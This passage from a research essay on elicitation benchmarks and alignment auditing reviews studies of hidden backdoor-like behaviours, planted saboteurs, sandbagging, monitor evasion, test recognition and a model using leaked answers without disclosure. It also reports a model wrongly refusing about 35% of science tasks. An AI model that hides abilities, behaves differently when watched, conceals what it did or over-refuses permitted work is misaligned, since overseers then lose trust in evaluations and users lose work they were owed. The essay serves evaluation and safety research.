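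Noisy tools also distracted the auditor. After the honesty adjustment, models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor investigated these false leads. With Petri's summaries, the auditor sent about a third as many prompts of its own. It identified models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using plain chat, but identified models with a strong concern for animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using plain chat.

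In other cases, the auditor had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for sycophancy.

One tool worked well on the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. With plain chat, the auditor rarely discovered this behaviour. The tool had the model write batches of user messages, and some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. These messages led the auditor to a new and correct hypothesis, and it then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

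Anthropic's own audits also lost evidence in a test. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. Its overall reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur, while a person who also read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. The summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but when these were combined into overall reports, it was lost among many milder problems. The comparison was unusually hard, however, because the benign versions also misbehaved more than the Claude models then in public use.

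Auditors can also settle on an idea too early, as the models in BBQ-Bench did. The agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and it found a model's hidden objective in 13% of runs. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time, so the gain is no larger than one would expect from repeating the audit a few times and recognising the right answer.

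### Finding a trigger for a known behaviour

Other studies name the behaviour in advance and hide only the prompts that trigger it. The auditor then knows what success looks like and can learn from each attempt. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models for this search and compared the approach to amortised Bayesian inference. If x is a prompt and y the desired response, Bayes' rule gives

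$$P(x \mid y) \propto P(y \mid x)\,P(x)$$

Calculating this for every possible prompt is impossible, so the investigator model learns to produce likely prompts directly from a description of the response.

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the creators of MT-InfoSeek) measured how many queries such searches need. The three tasks were to make a model retract a correct answer, ignore a preference the user had stated, and produce harmful text. The table averages the results over five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

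| Source of prompts | Retracts correct answer | Ignores preference | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing test cases | 4.4% | 25.0% | – |
| A model prompted with the goal | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| A model trained on past conversations | 10.4% | 0% | 14.5% |
| A model that learns from the audited model's replies, one turn | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| The same, two turns | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

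The paper's main results are average success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% on the three tasks with a few thousand queries. These averages count only the better of the one-turn and two-turn searches for each audited model. An auditor who didn't know which was better would have to run both, using more queries, or accept a lower success rate.

The paper also states that existing tests find few or no failures. That is true for four of the five models on the first task. On the second task, existing tests found more failures on average than the search did, and three models failed 35% to 40% of these tests. The second task has only 20 conversations, so the comparison is imprecise.

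Huang and colleagues stopped the training at different points to plot success against the number of queries. Learning from the audited model's replies was clearly the most efficient method. Training on past conversations needed 10 to 100 times as much data, but an auditor can reuse the result for other behaviours. The researchers suggest that this could make the extra data worthwhile when there are more than 100 behaviours to test.

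The learning auditor usually settled on one kind of prompt that worked and repeated it with small changes, so a high success rate doesn't mean that the search found many different failures. After the first few successes, another prompt of the same kind reveals little about the audited model. To measure coverage, an evaluator should count distinct failures per thousand queries.

Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, gave the auditor the broader goal of finding a model's weaknesses in a field such as law or forecasting. Their auditor reads questions the model has answered correctly and incorrectly, along with the model's reasoning. It writes a hypothesis about the model's weaknesses, tests it with a new question, and revises it after seeing the result. The auditor's questions were harder when it knew which answers had been wrong,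 and harder still when it could also read the reasoning. Another way of summarising weaknesses led to equally hard questions on a test of truthfulness but took nearly twice as many model calls.

A count of finished questions leaves out much of the work in this method. A second model rejected 40% to 70% of the proposed questions as wrong, too easy or off-topic, and a similarity check removed another 20% to 50%.

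AI can also make human auditors' queries more productive. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to expose failures in a model. On average, 4.0% of their prompts succeeded without AI assistance and 14.2% with it. Thirty people did better with assistance, six did worse, and the other 35 exposed no failures in either condition.

### A limit on testing by prompts alone

All these searches use earlier answers to find better prompts. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a case in which earlier answers can't help in this way. An auditor sees only a model's outputs and may choose m queries one at a time. The model is either safe or unsafe, and an unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one except on a hidden set of triggering inputs. Each input belongs to this set with probability ε, independently of the others.

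Under these assumptions, the probability that any of the m queries finds a trigger is at most mε, however cleverly the auditor chooses them. The worst-case expected error in the auditor's estimate of the risk in real use is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1 - m\varepsilon)$$

where L is the difference in expected harm between triggering and ordinary inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof has two main steps:

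1. Suppose the first query misses. The miss says nothing about other inputs, so any new input still has probability ε of being a trigger. The same is true after every later miss, and adding up the probabilities for m queries gives at most mε.
2. If every query misses, the answers are identical to those of a safe model. The auditor must give the same estimate in both cases, although the true risks differ, so the estimate is wrong in at least one of them.

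With ε = 0.001, a hundred queries have at most a 10% chance of finding a trigger. Random sampling takes 1,000 queries on average to find one, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. As with the single-point functions, a query that finds no trigger rules out almost none of the possibilities.

The theorem has two limitations. In the example with a hundred queries and L = 1, it guarantees an error of only 0.0002, because triggers are on average as rare in real use as in the tests. The argument also holds only if real use involves many more inputs than the auditor can try. If users only ever sent one known input, a single query would be enough.

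Large hidden risks arise when a condition is rare in tests but common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that developers test mostly in dry weather and a customer drives in snow. For an auditor who samples test inputs at random, the error is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1 - \varepsilon)^m$$

where δ is the share of triggering inputs in real use. With δ = 0.5, L = 1 and the same ε and m, this is 0.11. But an auditor who chooses queries can simply ask about snow. To rule out that advantage as well, Srivastava assumes that triggers depend on a secret which the auditor can't feasibly work out, and relies on standard but unproven assumptions from cryptography.

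### Typical models

Srivastava leaves open whether adaptive choice helps with less extreme models, and says the bounds don't imply that typical trained models contain such triggers. The evidence suggests that adaptive choice often helps. When Huang and colleagues trained their auditor on a single conversation, it still succeeded in about 30% of cases on average across the whole test set, so the triggers must have had something in common. The model that favoured Anthropic's researchers also didn't meet the theorem's assumptions, because the user messages it wrote revealed the condition.

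These successes involve only behaviours that auditors found, which may have been the easier ones to find. Even a catalogue as large as *WeirdChat* can't show how many behaviours its searches missed.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues tested models whose planted behaviour appears only when their instructions indicate that nobody will review the replies. Ten prompting techniques, with 100 responses each, could not distinguish five such models from five controls. The researchers then briefly trained each model on examples that openly showed the behaviour, updating only a small fraction of its parameters. When they updated 5%, all five models with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than their controls.

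The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were based on, although the researchers had chosen models whose behaviour was relatively clear. The researchers then applied the method to Qwen3.6-35B, an open model without planted behaviours. The *WeirdChat* searches had found prompts that made this model claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. For the false claims about code, training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% of the effect of full training. For the other two behaviours, it produced none of that effect.

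This approach avoids the search for a trigger by using access that the theorem excludes. Kane and colleagues have not established how often it raises false alarms or misses a behaviour, and it doesn't reveal when the behaviour would appear. It also requires the auditor to suspect the right kind of behaviour. Each candidate behaviour needs its own examples and training runs, so the work grows with the number of candidates. For the smaller models, each run took 14 to 89 minutes on one processor.

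## When does such a benchmark support a conclusion in a safety evaluation?

Safety evaluators might use scores for active elicitation to conclude that a model can do experimental research, that an AI auditor would find a flaw in another model, or that an agent would discover facts about its situation that nobody had told it. Once the evaluator has ruled out shortcuts, a high score shows that the model can do what the benchmark asks. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the software may have limited its performance, or it may not have tried.

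An evaluator worried about dangerous research, or about agents that can tell a test from real use, hopes for a low score, while one who wants to rely on an AI auditor hopes for a high score. The evidence therefore has to meet different conditions for each conclusion.

### Success without useful queries

A high score means little if the model can guess the target without making queries. The evaluator can check this by running the benchmark with a query budget of zero and the same number of guesses. In BBQ-Bench, some models' success curves start above zero. Wu and colleagues explain that these models solved functions from the sample inputs and outputs alone. Even a small chance of guessing correctly adds up over many rounds, as the earlier calculation for GPT-4.1 shows.

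The target should also be new to the model. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) raises the concern that models do well at scientific discovery by recalling textbook systems. One remedy is to change a familiar law, for example by making the force of a simulated spring grow with the square of the stretch instead of in proportion to it. If a model does much better on the ordinary spring than on an altered one of similar complexity, it probably relies on recall. *ExplorationBench* (2026) uses unfamiliar simulated worlds for the same reason, and also tests whether agents can apply their discoveries to tasks they haven't seen.

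Test games can be novel to different degrees. *Witness* tests whether training on games with hidden rules carries over to other games, and it separates new combinations of familiar rules from entirely new rules. A model might handle the new combinations but fail on the new rules.

Another common check is to compare scores on public and private tasks. *DiG-bench* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro won similar shares of its 21 public and 49 private games. The model came out before the public games, so it can't have trained on them, and the result shows only that the two sets are about equally hard. If a later model does much better on the public games, that would suggest it has trained on them.

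Finally, nothing else in the test should give the answer away. The evaluator can show the test inputs to a copy of the model that has made no queries. This check would have exposed the revealing test strings in BBQ-Bench. The evaluator should also search the records for answers the model found elsewhere. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that if a model recognises a benchmark and looks up its answer key, the score no longer measures only the intended ability.

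Models don't always disclose that they found a leaked answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes programming tasks whose files already contained the solution. The model used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. A test with hidden functions should therefore keep their source code out of the model's reach.

### Fair references and separate scores

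An efficiency score is fair only if the model could have reached the reference with the information it had. Suppose a model knows that a hidden function takes whole numbers from 1 to 16 and returns 0 or 1, but not that the function has a threshold. The function could then be any of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities, and the model needs all 16 queries to be certain. Scoring it against a reference of four queries, which assumes a threshold, would make perfect play look wasteful. The evaluator can detect this problem by giving a strong algorithm exactly the instructions that the model received and checking whether it reaches the reference. BoxingGym's EIG scores fail this condition in some runs, as described earlier.

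The evaluator should also score the choice of queries separately from inference, for example by having each system interpret data that another collected. A combined score can hide a skill that matters for safety. A model that chooses poor experiments but interprets results well would score badly on a test that requires both, yet it could still help a scientist who chooses the experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same kind of gap in auditing, between how well tools produced evidence and how well auditors used it.

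### Letting the model do its best

A low score may come from the harness, the prompt or the task format. Capability elicitation is meant to remove these obstacles. The AI Security Institute's protocol cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times the compute would have.

The institute gives its researchers a checklist. They establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They look for egregious failures and fix them, make sure the model can use suitable tools, and keep trying prompts until they run out of promising ones. They can also generate several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other. Researchers also report techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

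The checklist also covers data leakage, which can make elicitation look more successful than it was. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 20 tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of success on each task whatever the prompt. If the results are independent, the best prompt will score about 71% on average by luck. The evaluator should choose the prompt on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

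How much elicitation an evaluation needs depends on which users the evaluator is concerned about. The institute notes that people who might misuse a model differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A score from a simple prompt may reflect what a novice could do with the model but understate what a well-funded group could do.

The clearest known failure of this condition is in ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize measured 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model with different harnesses. The format can matter too. *DiG-bench* translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into a text format, with short strings instead of large grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro won all five in about as many steps as people took, although it had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. This suggests that the grid format was a large part of the difficulty, though five games are a small sample and the translation may have made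 them easier in other ways.

More elaborate software doesn't always help. On the 20 hardest games in *DiG-bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 did no better with agent software than with the basic harness, which already preserves a model's reasoning where the provider allows it. Evaluators therefore have to try several setups to find out which one a model needs.

Safeguards can also lower a score. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments. It mistook science questions for dangerous ones and handed over to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The handover was recorded only in a separate log, so a score under Fable 5's name could partly measure Opus 4.8. The evaluators therefore also reported results for the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone.

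This problem could easily affect tests of research ability. Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5.1 with safeguards that can pass some requests about AI research to Claude Opus 5. For some of its tests of dangerous knowledge, the company used a version of the model without the usual refusals, which is better for measuring what the model could do.

### Is the model trying?

A model may also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model deliberately asked poor questions, an evaluator might conclude that it couldn't do research. Most experiments on this threat use models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers can then use the password to confirm that the model still has the ability.

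*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability, even if they came from a narrow field. When researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) made the test harder by building some models in the usual way and others with a new method based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce unwanted output. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but directly adjusting the model's internal activity did not. The resistant model mentioned earlier, whose programming ability only fine-tuning recovered, was the circuit-broken one. The paper recommends fine-tuning where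 possible, and found signs that combining techniques works better than using one.

In these studies, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could find this out for themselves. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The other three were benign but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It missed one of the underperformers and suspected all three benign models, so it classified only one of the five correctly.

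With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored every underperforming model to full performance. But it sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

For a capability score, the evaluator doesn't need that proof. If training on one demonstration raises a model's score from 30% to 70%, the higher figure is the better estimate of what the model can do, whatever the reason for the lower one. But Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities locked by a password may be easier to recover than those a model hides for its own reasons. Training on demonstrations of other tasks didn't work, so the evaluator needs demonstrations of the task being tested. For active elicitation, these would be complete records of good queries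 and correct conclusions.

Another approach comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. On 100 yes/no questions, someone who knows nothing should get about 50 right. Guessing would produce a score of 35 or lower only 0.2% of the time, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour answers in a particular position instead of avoiding the correct ones, so the method could not catch them.

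The method also doesn't carry over well to hidden functions. Guessing almost never identifies the function, so there is hardly any room to score below chance. The evaluator could instead check whether a model's queries are worse than random ones. With the 16 thresholds, a random first query has an average EIG of 0.72 bits. A system that scans from x = 1 starts with only 0.34 bits, but it may simply be using a naive strategy.

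The best evidence from 2026 on whether leading models hide their abilities is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to underperform, can do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. This shows that the model could hide an ability, but not that it would without being told to.

Anthropic examined 800 transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.1 on tests of dangerous capabilities and generally found no signs of underperformance. If the transcripts are a random sample, visible signs probably occur in fewer than 0.4% of such transcripts. This is only weak evidence about hidden underperformance, because reading transcripts was one of the methods that failed in Taylor and colleagues' experiment.

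### Recognising a test

A model that can tell when someone is testing it could behave well, or badly, only during tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. The researchers showed each model 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked it up to five questions about which kind each record was. They chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could fail with another.

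Li and colleagues' main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model in each company's series did best. They recommend reporting such figures alongside the results of safety evaluations.

These figures show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they think about it unasked or act on it. A model could also lie about what it recognises. Neither these figures nor the earlier ones for Claude Opus 4.6 measure active elicitation. To measure it, an evaluator could remove the obvious signs of a test from the text and leave clues that the agent has to look for, such as file dates.

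There is stronger evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* describes an experiment in which OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo altered a model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they suppressed thoughts about being in a test, and less common when they added such thoughts. The experiment measured conduct, so it doesn't show how much recognition changes ability scores.

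Models often mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Apollo found this in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, given how often it mentioned that it might be in a test and how short the testing period was. OpenAI says evaluators can treat a test in which a model reasons about its grading much like one it saw in training.

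Counting such remarks can miss cases where a model takes a conversation for a test without saying so. Anthropic translated the internal activity of an early version of Mythos 5.1 into text, and the results suggested that this sometimes happened.

Building tests from real tasks may make a model less likely to recognize that it is being tested. When OpenAI had Astra continue about 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases. That is much lower than Apollo's figures, although the two used different methods. Tests that use hidden functions and puzzles are hard to build this way because they clearly differ from ordinary work. An evaluator who wants to rely on a low score on such a test should assume that the model knows it is being tested, and use fine-tuning to check whether it can score higher.

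### How many tasks are enough?

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its runs on a benchmark with 20 tasks, each run twice. If all 40 results are independent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or about 6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points either way.

But two runs on the same task are seldom independent. With n tasks, m runs per task, a success rate of p and a correlation of ρ between runs on the same task, the standard error is

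$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\bigl(1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

The table gives the standard error in percentage points for 20 tasks and a success rate of 80%.

| Runs per task | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.3 | 8.9 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator can bring the standard error below 6.3 points only by adding tasks, not by repeating runs. To estimate the correlation, the evaluator has to run at least some tasks more than once, which *DiG-bench* did for only a few combinations of model and game.

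Small samples are especially risky when the evaluator hopes for a low score. If a model fails all 20 tasks in single runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who could make ten independent attempts and recognise a success would succeed 78% of the time.

Such calculations are rare in published work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

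### Does the score measure the right thing?

Even a precise score may not measure what the benchmark's name suggests. Bean and colleagues use a term from psychology, construct validity, for the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. About 53% of the papers they reviewed offered at least some evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

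One way to check construct validity is to compare how benchmarks rank models. Benchmarks of the same ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and more similarly than benchmarks of different abilities do (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks of the same capability. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, affected agreement more than a shared subject did.

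One of their examples is BBQ, an older test of social bias unrelated to BBQ-Bench. Its accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. A benchmark of active elicitation could also mostly measure general ability. To find out, an evaluator could rank many models on several such benchmarks and on reasoning tests without queries. If the benchmarks with queries measure a distinct skill, their scores should correlate more with each other than with the reasoning tests.

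Early results suggest that these benchmarks don't always agree. Prime Agent, a product that runs Claude Opus 5, scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, but on the hardest games in *DiG-bench* it did no better than Opus 5 with the basic harness. The benchmarks may test different skills, or the product may suit ARC-AGI-3 unusually well.

### Does it predict real research or auditing?

The most important question for a safety decision is whether a benchmark score predicts performance in the intended use, which is called predictive validity. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) adds a stricter requirement, incremental validity, which means that adding the score should improve predictions based on a model's general ability alone. It says that the relationship between benchmark scores and practical usefulness is still largely unknown in its own field, common-sense reasoning. *Benchmarked Yet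 Not Measured* (2026) argues, from cases in fields such as education and healthcare, that success on benchmarks often predicts usefulness poorly.

For active elicitation, nobody appears to have published a study that compares models' scores on hidden functions or games with how well the same models do actual experiments or audits. Such a study would need many models, because with only ten, a correlation of 0.7 between the score and research performance would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.92. Separating the score's contribution from that of general ability would require even more models.

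AuditBench comes closer to the intended use because its auditors investigate real language models. But suppose an evaluator treats a clean audit as evidence that a new model has no hidden flaw, when the prior chance of a flaw is 20% and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor would find the flaw 58% of the time, the success rate with AuditBench's best tool, a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw to 9.5%. If the auditor would find the flaw only 22% of the time, the average for the hardest group of models, a clean audit lowers the chance to 16%. The conclusion therefore depends on which planted behaviours a real flaw would resemble.

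AuditBench also can't test the assumption about false alarms, because every audited model has a planted behaviour and the auditor always submits ten guesses. To draw this conclusion, an evaluator should add models without planted behaviours, as Taylor and colleagues did, and let the auditor report that it found nothing.

### The conditions applied to BBQ-Bench

BBQ-Bench is a useful case because Wu and colleagues describe its tasks, settings and weaknesses in detail.

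| Condition | Does BBQ-Bench meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model can't guess the target without queries | Not always. Models solved some functions from the samples. |
| The target is new to the model | Doubtful. Some rules are familiar, such as prime numbers, and the full list is public. |
| The test items don't reveal the target | No, for at least one function. |
| The model could reach the reference | Not for the cubic, unless the model knew the form of the function. |
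| Query choice has its own score | No. The main score depends on predictions. |
| The harness lets the model do its best | Unclear. Only short notes and past queries carry over between rounds. |
| The model is trying | Not tested. |
| The sample is large enough | Only for large differences. There are 20 functions, with two to eight runs each. |
| Scores predict real performance | Not tested. |

The benchmark still supports some conclusions. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 92.5% has a standard error of 2.9 points if its 80 runs are independent and 5.9 points if runs on the same function always agree. Guessing and revealing test items may have raised the score, but they can't explain all of it. The record shows the model finding a cut-off by repeatedly halving the range, which is direct evidence that it could choose good queries for that kind of function.

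The low scores support much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran only twice on each function, and the harness dropped any reasoning that didn't fit into the notes. Its score shows that it did worse than Gemini in this setup, but it may still be able to identify the functions it missed.

A different choice of functions would also change every model's score, so a regulator couldn't sensibly set a limit of, say, 50%. Wu and colleagues deliberately included some functions that every model could solve and others that none could, to spread the scores out. The scores also correlate closely with those on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that involves no queries, so general ability may account for much of the ranking.

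Most of these faults are easy to fix. Evaluators could generate new functions for each evaluation, include runs without queries and, as Wu and colleagues propose, require models to give the rule as a program. They could also swap records between models and fine-tune a low-scoring model on successful records from other functions. Testing the link to real research would take a separate study in which the same models carry out actual experiments and experts grade the results without knowing which model produced them.
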